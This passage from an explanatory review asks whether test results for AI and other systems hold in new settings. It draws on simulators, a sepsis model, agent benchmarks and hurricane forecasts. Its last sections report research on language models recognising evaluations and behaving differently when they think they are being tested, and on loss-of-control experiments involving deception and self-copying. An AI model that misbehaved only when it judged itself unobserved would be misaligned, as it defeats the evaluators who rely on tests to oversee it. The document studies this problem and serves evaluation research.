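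Engineers who check whether two settings are similar face the same trade-off. The vision system was right on 60% of foggy images in the first town. The engineers run it on foggy images from a new town and have to choose a cut-off below which they will call the fog different. To keep the sums simple, assume that its true accuracy there is either still 60% or has fallen to 50%:

| Foggy images tested | Engineers call the fog different if the system gets | Chance of a false mismatch, if accuracy is still 60% | Chance of a false match, if accuracy is now 50% |
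|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | fewer than 50 right | 2% | 54% |
| 100 | fewer than 55 right | 13% | 18% |
| 400 | fewer than 220 right | 2% | 3% |

With 100 images, the lower cut-off almost never leads to needless work, but it misses the drop more than half the time. Statistics can't determine which cut-off is better, because that depends on how serious each error is and how likely a drop is. Using 400 images makes both errors rare but costs about four times as much.

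The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's argument in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. Testers who followed this advice would report q, and a buyer or regulator who knew L would decide whether q was low enough. This division of labour is attractive because testers may know little about the buyer's possible losses, and nobody has appointed them to decide how much risk other people should run.

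Rudner had already replied to a version of this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, so the question of how much evidence is enough comes up again. This reply seems a bit hasty, because a tester could report 2% as a degree of belief without claiming to have established it. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends a repaired version of its conclusion. This defence relies partly on the form in which scientists have to communicate their results to policy makers.

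Douglas replies more convincingly that scientists risk error long before they have a probability to report. They choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret what they find, and the people who receive the final figure usually can't see those choices. The engineers, for example, have to decide whether to throw out images taken through a smeared lens and whether sea mist counts as fog. Either choice might move q from one side of 0.5% to the other, and a buyer who sees only q could not correct for it. Testers can and probably should report their main choices along with the probability, but they still have to judge which are important enough to mention.

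In machine learning, developers weigh errors against each other before testing starts. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, describes Koray Karaca's work on how developers train a model to reduce its total error. They can weight different kinds of error differently or equally. Equal weighting is also a judgement about which errors matter, because developers who train a cancer detector that way treat a missed tumour as no worse than a false alarm.

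### The same detector where mines are rarer

Even when individual scenarios match, test results can mislead if some scenarios are far more common in one setting than in the other. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that travels ahead of soldiers and reports whether the route is mined. In a test with 100 mined and 100 clear cases, it flags 99 of the mined cases (a sensitivity of 99%) and passes 95 of the clear ones (a specificity of 95%). A naive analyst would call it 97% accurate.

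The soldiers want to know how likely it is that a flagged route is really mined. If a share m of all routes are mined, Bayes' theorem gives

P(mined | flagged) = 0.99 × m / (0.99 × m + 0.05 × (1 − m))

For 10,000 routes, this works out as follows:

| Share of routes that are mined | Mined routes flagged | Clear routes flagged | Chance that a flagged route is mined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, as in the test | 4,950 | 250 | 95% |
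| One in ten | 990 | 450 | 69% |
| One in a hundred | 99 | 495 | 17% |

The mines, the soil and the detector could be the same in all three rows. Someone who compared real routes with test routes one at a time would find a good match for each, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity would be the same as in the test. But where mines are rare, most flags are false alarms, because clear routes far outnumber mined ones.

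Even when a flagged route has only a 17% chance of being mined, the decision rule favours a detour if the loss from taking it is less than 17% of the loss from driving over a mine, which is nearly always true. The greater danger is that five detours in six are unnecessary, and soldiers who notice this may start to ignore the flags. A report that a route is clear becomes more trustworthy when mines are rarer. When one route in ten is mined, about one in 860 of the routes that the machine passes has a mine, compared with about one in 9,400 when one route in a hundred is mined.

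As with the foggy images, the test doesn't have to match the real proportions if analysts reweight the results. Porter and colleagues are more cautious about training data, because a clue that helps the machine when half the routes are mined may be useless when only one in a hundred is.

### What people infer from one answer

People often judge similarity without any formal test, by asking a chatbot a few questions and deciding from the answers what else to use it for. Vafa and colleagues studied this in a survey. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

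People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would lead to revisions, and used more of those. BERT predicted revisions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 (guessing scores 0.5). It predicted that people were more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

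Vafa and colleagues then compared these beliefs with the answers of eight real models. The comparison depends on how much a wrong answer costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs α, and a user believes with probability b that the model will be right, it makes sense to use the model when

b > α × (1 − b), which means b > α / (1 + α)

An α of 1 gives a cut-off of 50%, and an α of 99 gives one of 99%. At the 50% cut-off, people's beliefs fitted GPT-4 best, scoring 0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. At 99%, they fitted GPT-4 worst, scoring 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca. The researchers concluded that large models can give people false confidence, which does most harm when mistakes have serious consequences.

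The gap at 99% is small. The beliefs used to compute these scores were BERT's predictions for 500 sampled pairs of questions. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Users have also had more time to learn what such models get wrong.

A hypothetical example from Vafa and colleagues shows, without relying on the survey, that a better model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, it will get a third of them wrong. The first model will make no mistakes if its user gives it only arithmetic.

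Other researchers have described similar overconfidence. In an earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls inferring broad competence from success on a narrow task a "fallacy of composition", and suggests that people may be more prone to it when they think of the system as human.

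### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

People also tend to assume that what they find hard is hard for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people found harder.

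In another experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or ChatGPT, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while ChatGPT got 66% of both right. Giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to ChatGPT would have got 72% right overall, compared with 66% for ChatGPT alone.

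After 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of participants still made the mistake of choosing ChatGPT for everything when the researchers had given it a name and a human manner, compared with 15% when they had presented it as a black box. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people.

A false inference can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some parents saw mistakes a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat in response to a question about which one to buy. Others saw stranger mistakes, such as advice on baby food in response to the same question. When the researchers then let parents choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second.

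People who rated Dewey's answers found most of them very useful, but some of the parents had apparently treated a strange mistake as typical of how the chatbot would answer them. This is a false match based on a failure, so the harm fell on the parents who went without a useful system.

More recent evidence makes it less clear that strange mistakes have this effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

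Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. A participant who cared only about the money would have bid 45 cents if they expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time and 25 cents if they expected 50%, so bids fell less than the error rates seem to justify. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may reasonably have expected to do worse than the examples.

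Errors on easy diagrams led to bids of 23 cents and errors on hard ones to 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was designed to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it can't rule out a smaller effect. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange errors if they can see where the errors occur. That could explain why the parents reacted differently, since the diagram errors followed a simple pattern while the parents saw only isolated mistakes.

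Knowing where a system fails can be worth a lot even if the system doesn't improve. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches this conclusion with an economic model of systems that do very well on one task and badly on a similar one. For example, an assistant might be right 60% of the time in a job where it needs to be right 70% of the time to be worth using. Someone who knows only the average should not use it. But if it is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 30% of the other, someone who can tell the halves apart should use it for the first half.

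### Exams made for people

Short exams work for people because examiners can assume a lot about them. Porter and colleagues point out that a sixteen-year-old taking a driving test needs only a brief eye check. Human eyes and muscles work much the same way in everyone, and sixteen years of daily life have already tested this teenager's. Examiners can't assume as much about a self-driving car, which might pass the same test and then fail to recognise something no human driver would miss.

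Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about written exams. People misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a "keystone". In their notation, f is one way of understanding an idea, f\* is the correct way, and Fₕ is the set of all the ways in which people understand it. S is a keystone if, for every f in Fₕ,

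f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies that f = f\*

This guarantee covers only the ways of understanding in Fₕ. If a language model can misunderstand an idea in a way that no person would, it might answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Exams made for people are therefore valid tests of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand ideas as people do.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models misunderstand things differently by asking seven of them to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When they had to decide whether something was an example, their reported failure rate was 0.55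 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, which corresponds to wrong answers about 28% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote a verse that didn't rhyme.

The tests used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also did not have people do the same tasks for comparison, although they give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. The failure rates affect how much the argument about exams matters in practice, but not the argument itself.

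Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a longer exam, in which a model had to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly to pass. They then checked whether it could answer ten more questions about the same concept. Adding the classification questions to the exam made them only slightly better at identifying the models that could answer the later ten.

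## How well have test results carried over in practice?

Researchers have measured some robots, medical tools and language models in a test and again in another setting. When the second score is lower, the new setting may have made the system worse at the same job. But the second job may also have been harder or marked more strictly, in which case the first result could still be sound. Published comparisons often mix these causes, though some give enough detail to separate them.

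### Robots in buildings they have not entered

Schiaffonati mentions several early prediction methods alongside the rescue example, including one from a 2018 workshop paper by Amigoni and three colleagues, *Predicting Robot Performance: Why and How*. That year, Amigoni and Castelli also described a system that generates large amounts of test data for mapping programs in simulation.

Luperto, Castelli and Amigoni (2021), in *Predicting Performance of SLAM Algorithms*, used such data to predict a robot's mapping error from a floor plan:

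1. They ran a common mapping program on a virtual robot in 100 simulated buildings, and measured how far its estimate of its own path strayed from the true path.
2. On each floor plan they drew a skeleton of lines midway between the walls, and calculated how far a robot would travel along it to see the whole building.
3. They fitted a straight line that relates this distance to the error.

The distance alone accounted for 83% of the variation in average position error between buildings, and adding other features, such as area or number of rooms, explained little more. Luperto and colleagues think longer routes cause more error partly because they pass through long corridors and large open spaces, which have few landmarks.

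The predictions held up fairly well in the researchers' own laboratory, a square hall nine metres wide. The researchers predicted a position error of 0.111 metres, and a real robot averaged 0.086 metres over ten runs. The prediction for heading error was much worse, at 0.018 radians compared with a measured 0.066.

They also tried the method on recordings of another robot in an L-shaped industrial hall. That robot's laser scanner covered only 80 degrees, while the virtual robot's covered 270. Simulating both robots in the hall shows where the prediction went wrong:

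| Position error in metres | Empty hall | Furnished hall |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the floor plan | 0.128 | 0.138 |
| Simulated, with the virtual robot | 0.146 | 0.164 |
| Simulated, with the real robot's sensors | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Measured on the real robot | 0.189 | 0.267 |

In the furnished hall, the prediction was 0.129 metres too low. Of that error, 0.081 metres came from switching from the virtual robot to the real robot's configuration, 0.026 from the floor-plan method, and 0.022 from the difference between simulation and reality. The new building therefore mattered less than the different robot. This split is approximate because Luperto and colleagues had to infer the scanner's field of view from its data and guess how accurately the wheels measured distance.

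They recommend collecting new simulated data whenever the robot differs a lot from the original. Someone could in principle do this for both of Schiaffonati's rescue configurations, which differ in their sensors, and compare the predictions. But the floor plan of a damaged building may be wrong, and mapping error is only part of what rescuers care about. In another paper that year, Luperto, Castelli and colleagues (2021) still wrote that, apart from informal experience, there was no established way to estimate a robot's performance in a new scenario before running it there.

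### Simulators and robot arms

Many recent studies rebuild a real scene in a simulator, run the same robot policies in both and compare the success rates. They usually summarise the match with Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 if the results lie exactly on any rising straight line, so a high r does not mean that the simulated and real success rates are equal.

*SimFoundry* (2026) shows how far apart they can be. These are the success rates of three policies on two tasks:

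| Task | Policy | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | π₀ | 100% | 34% |
| Stacking dishes | π₀.₅ | 100% | 64% |
| Stacking dishes | GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Storing a marker | π₀ | 48% | 4% |
| Storing a marker | π₀.₅ | 60% | 20% |
| Storing a marker | GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% |

The correlations are 0.88 for the dishes and 0.92 for the marker, and the simulator never ranked a worse policy above a better one. Its results would have been good enough for picking the best policy, but they would have led someone to conclude that GR00T N1.6 couldn't stack dishes at all, although it succeeded 40% of the time on the real robot.

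Three policies are also very few for a correlation. If the simulated and real results were unrelated, three pairs of numbers would still give an r of 0.88 or more about 16% of the time.

Other simulators come closer to the real success rates. *DREAM* (2026) tested three kinds of policy on two tasks. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real rates, except in one case where both were equally low. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports an r of 0.91 over three tasks, with similar simulated and real rates. The simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) slightly overestimated success, even though its 20 starting positions per task came from the same distribution as its training data, where a learned simulator should be most accurate.

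Some simulators underestimate real-world success and others overestimate it, so engineers can't apply a standard correction. Even within *SimFoundry*, the gap between real and simulated success ranges from 32 to 66 points.

Some of the gaps may be due to chance. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that the simulator often tracked policies' progress during training. For example, one policy for packing toys peaked after 5,000 training steps and was much worse by 7,000, both in the simulator and on the robot. The study attributes the remaining differences to appearance, physics and the small number of trials, 16 to 27 for each version of a policy. With so few trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 19 to 25 percentage points.

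The closest match between simulated and real-world results is in *RoboWorld* (2026), whose simulator is a neural network that generates video of what the robot would see. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with the real-world RoboArena leaderboard, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which compiles several such comparisons. The match improved as the researchers added more varied environments and tasks. But RoboArena compares policies two at a time, so the correlation is mainly evidence that the simulator ranks policies correctly.

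The finding that a simulator matches reality is itself a test result, and it may not carry over to the other tasks people use the simulator for. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the PolaRiS simulator matched real results much better than earlier simulated benchmarks. But *SimFoundry* reports that most policies did badly on its own tasks in PolaRiS, especially on tasks for which the policies had received extra training on real data.

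A simulator can help find failures even if its success rates are wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes how Google's robotics team used a video-generating model to find unsafe behaviour, which they then reproduced on a real robot. The model underestimated how often the robot would succeed. Estimating a success rate is more demanding. In one study the paper cites, adding simulated trials to real ones did not make the estimate more precise when simulated and real results were only weakly correlated.

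Serious driving failures are too rare to compare using a few dozen trials. Zhao and colleagues found that, despite much work on closing the gap between simulators and real roads, engineers had no rigorous way to measure a driving simulator's fidelity and use it to estimate risk on the road.

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Epic Systems, a hospital records software company, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. Epic reported that the first version scored 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites on AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, on which guessing would score 0.5.

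In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it detected only a third of sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

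Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so the difference in their results is not simply a failure to carry over. Epic identified cases from billing codes and timed the start of sepsis by when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

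Later results suggest that both the hospital and the definition mattered. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from nine hospitals that Lyons and colleagues studied in 2023. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, a large spread for a single study. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. But even the highest AUROC among the nine hospitals was below Epic's lowest figure, so something they shared, perhaps the definition, probably lowered all the scores.

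Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the alert catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
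| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's result carried over this time, as measured by AUROC. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site on the same patients, which is a much fairer comparison than one across studies. But every site had first retrained the model on its own past patients, so the study doesn't show how well the model works without retraining.

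The alert threshold did not carry over from Emory to Michigan. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases, probably many more. A hospital may therefore still need its own data to set the threshold, even when the AUROC is what it expected.

The last row matters too. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out people who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This was 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alert there catches

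0.60 × (1 − 0.30) = 42%

of all cases instead of 60%. How much this matters to a hospital depends on how quickly it runs blood tests.

### The same patients, marked differently

Two other studies kept the hospital and the patients the same and changed only how they scored the second version. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently on 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts health system. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used.

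Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated one model in two ways on the same patients. The model produces a new score for each patient every few minutes. Researchers usually take each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. Counting every score separately gave 0.62. This drop is larger than the one between Epic's original figures and the Michigan result.

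Both ways of counting are valid. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch might care about each patient's highest score, while a nurse who has to respond to each alert cares more about individual scores. But someone who compares a developer's figure of one kind with a hospital's figure of the other would see what looks like a large failure to carry over, even if the model worked equally well in both places.

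A different mix of patients can also change the score by itself, as with the foggy images. Under the definition used to train the model, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.92 for people who went home from the emergency department, 0.75 for those admitted from it, and 0.89 overall. A model can easily give someone with a sprained ankle a lower risk score than someone with sepsis, so a hospital that sees many minor cases will tend to report a higher AUROC. The median visit lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and nearly a day at Michigan, which probably explains part of the difference between 0.92 and 0.82.

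Patel and colleagues also compared outside tests of Epic's other tools with the company's own figures:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

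The deterioration tool seems to have carried over almost perfectly, but its average AUROC of 0.79 covers a range from 0.63 to 0.85, so a hospital could not count on that figure. The drop for the end-of-life tool probably overstates the problem, because two of its three outside studies covered only cancer patients. The third covered people aged 65 and over and found an AUROC of 0.82.

### Agents on benchmarks and on paid work

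METR, which measures what AI agents can do, has isolated the effect of stricter marking on software results. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but human reviewers found that none of it was ready to use as it stood. Common problems were missing tests and poor formatting.

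METR found a smaller gap with newer agents in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). SWE-bench is a benchmark of programming problems with automatic tests. Maintainers of some of the projects it draws on reviewed solutions that had passed the tests, and would have rejected about half. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to criticism.

In both studies, reviewers judged the same code that had passed the tests, so the agents had not become worse. A company that wants usable code still can't rely on the automatic score, because it needs to know how often passing code is good enough to use. That is a different question from whether agents would pass the tests as often on the company's own projects.

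*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video, and had people judge whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 2.1%. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a score of 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench, which uses different tasks and a different grading method.

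That is a drop of 75 points for one model, but most of it probably isn't a failure to carry over. Half of the freelance projects had taken a professional more than 11 hours, while most of the SWE-bench problems take a programmer less than an hour. Many of the projects also needed skills that a programming benchmark doesn't test. The comparison does show that a high score on short programming problems implies little about long projects in other fields.

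Agents have since become much better at the freelance projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The low scores of 2025 were therefore a poor guide to what agents could do a year later, so test results can also fail to carry over to newer agents.

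Scores on shorter tasks rose over the same period. METR summarises them as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

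If a 27-hour horizon carried over to freelance work, a model should complete well over half of the 11-hour projects. The best overall score of 41.3% seems a little low by that standard, but the longest projects lower it, and the marking is stricter. These figures don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the change of field. Marking software and design projects of the same length in the same way would help measure this.

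### Forecasting hurricanes

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a clear success. When the company introduced the model in June 2025, it reported tests on storms from 2023 and 2024. In those tests, the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 kilometres closer to the storm's actual location than those of a leading conventional model.

The 2026 season tested the model live on storms that formed after DeepMind ran those comparisons. Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. DeepMind's comparisons and Lowry's use different baselines, so they don't show whether the model's accuracy stayed exactly the same, but its advantage clearly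 carried over to live use. The official forecasts were also a demanding baseline, because the forecasters had been using AI models themselves since June 2025.

Several things made this case favourable. Weather follows the same physics every year, and forecasters work from similar observations. Testing on past storms matched the intended use well, since both required the model to predict the next few days. A forecast also does not change a storm's course, whereas a sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order tests that can affect who counts as having sepsis.

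Forecasters also learn within days how accurate a forecast was, and they largely agree on how to measure that. A storm's position is much less open to interpretation than when sepsis began or whether a client would accept a design. If the model started to fail, people would notice within a few storms. But the result covers a limited number of storms from part of one season, and it is weak evidence of how the model would do in a much warmer climate.

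### What reviews of the evidence found

For many kinds of AI study, nobody has taken a second measurement to check whether the results hold in another setting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, lists common reasons to doubt that results from a trial of people using AI will carry over. Researchers often recruit whoever is easy to reach, typically in rich Western countries. They also set short, artificial tasks or don't record exactly which AI system people used. The guidelines ask researchers to state what further evidence they would need before applying a finding to other people or tasks. They offer advice on running trials and don't measure how often the findings hold elsewhere.

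In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 experiments on behaviour that could make AI systems hard to control, such as deceiving people or copying themselves to other computers. Three of the researchers independently judged each study on several kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. They rated none of the 19 as having high external validity, often because the experiments took place in artificial settings.

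Despite a low rating, the behaviour may still occur in real use. Uuk and colleagues think the artificial settings may lead people to underestimate the danger. People may also overestimate it, since some of the experiments used contrived instructions that may have prompted the behaviour. Overall, Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The experiments covered models available up to mid-2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

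They doubt that responsible researchers could ever achieve high external validity in tests of the most dangerous behaviour. To find out whether a model would spread across the real internet, someone would have to give it the chance to do so. Hospitals can run a sepsis model silently before anyone acts on its scores, but there may be no equally safe way to observe this behaviour under real conditions.

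### Which differences did the most damage?

The largest gaps came from longer and broader work or from stricter marking, so they are weak evidence about whether the original results were sound. Among real changes of setting, the most damaging were a harder mix of cases, as in hospitals with many very ill patients, and changes to the system itself, such as a narrower scanner on a robot. Differences in appearance and physics between simulators and reality often changed success rates a lot but mostly preserved the ranking of policies. This ordering is rough because the results use measures that can't be converted into one another, such as metres of mapping error and points of AUROC.

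These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often results carry over. Most of the simulator studies come from people presenting their own simulators, who have little reason to publish a poor match. Hospital studies may overrepresent failures, since the failure of a product used in hundreds of hospitals makes a more interesting paper than its success. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and note that experiments which find nothing attract less attention. Many results are also never measured a second time. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals commonly adopt prediction tools without testing them on their own patients, and any failures there are missing from these figures.

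## How can an experiment be interpreted when the system reacts to it or keeps learning?

Repeating a measurement in a new setting works best when the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, and doesn't change between the two measurements. A sepsis model can't detect that it is being studied, but a language model may recognise a test and act differently because of it. Other systems learn from the cases they handle, so they may have changed by the time of the second measurement.

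### Telling a test from real use

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine language models transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For transcripts of agents at work, the best score was 0.95. However, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

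Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), whose paper *EvalDetectBench* reports Needham's scores, tried a similar exercise on 12 newer models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model up to five questions about every transcript. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. Companies have since released stronger models, which will be even better at spotting tests if the trend has continued.

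The scores also depend on how researchers ask. On a benchmark of real programming problems, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked where the conversation came from. Both answers are reasonable, because the problems are real but they are being used as a test. Every model also rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, whatever the topic. If most of the real-use transcripts come from one company's model, a high score may partly reflect an ability to recognise that model's style.

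A model that can classify a finished transcript as a test or real use when asked might never consider, in the middle of a task, whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues therefore treat models' scores on this classification as an upper bound on how much they notice unprompted. What models write unprompted about being tested gives a lower bound. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 responses from each of six models during tests, and over 93.9% contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. Yet a simple classifier could distinguish tests from real use based on the models' internal activity.

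That classifier may have learned to detect something other than whether a chat is real. Its final check used 100 real chats and 100 questions from an honesty benchmark, which also differ in subject and style, so a good score does not show which difference the classifier detects.

Some tests will look like tests however carefully people build them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between suspicion caused by the environment and suspicion caused by the task. Testers can make an artificial office network more realistic. But if nobody would yet give an AI system the task, such as a very high-stakes decision, a well-informed model has good reason to doubt that the task is real. The institute collected records of its own staff using a coding agent to compare ordinary tasks in real surroundings with its tests and work out whether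 the environment or the task was raising suspicion.

### When does recognition change the result?

Recognition distorts a result only if the model also acts on it. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share u of the situations it takes to be real and a share v of those it takes to be tests. It takes a share r of the test scenarios for tests, and a share s of the real ones. The rate of misbehaviour is then

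- in the test: r × v + (1 − r) × u
- in use: s × v + (1 − s) × u

and subtracting the first from the second gives

difference = (r − s) × (u − v)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, while the rate in use will be 4.5%. A model that misbehaves at the same rate however it classifies the situation will have the same rate in testing and in use, even if it recognises every test.

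Developers report more about the first factor than the second. The developers of the language model Beam used another model to look for responses in which Beam said it was being tested. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), such statements were about as common in most of the safety tests as in real traffic. The exception was a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The difference between the rates in tests and in real traffic is an estimate of r − s, and a small difference is reassuring if Beam says it is being tested whenever it recognises a test. The report warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

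A model's silence about being tested may also be becoming weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which covers the Anthropic team that studies the inside of models, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can solve a hard problem this way can presumably also notice a test without mentioning it.

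The system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's safety report on the model, relies on internal activity instead. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, the internal evidence linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether recognising the test made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

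That estimate could matter a lot. Suppose an audit found misbehaviour in 2% of all transcripts and none in the 43%. The rate in the remaining 57% would be 2/57, or 3.5%. If the two groups of scenarios were equally tempting, that would also be the best guess for real use. But the model may have recognised mainly the scenarios with the strongest temptations, because those look most contrived, and then 3.5% would be too low.

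### What is known about the effect on behaviour
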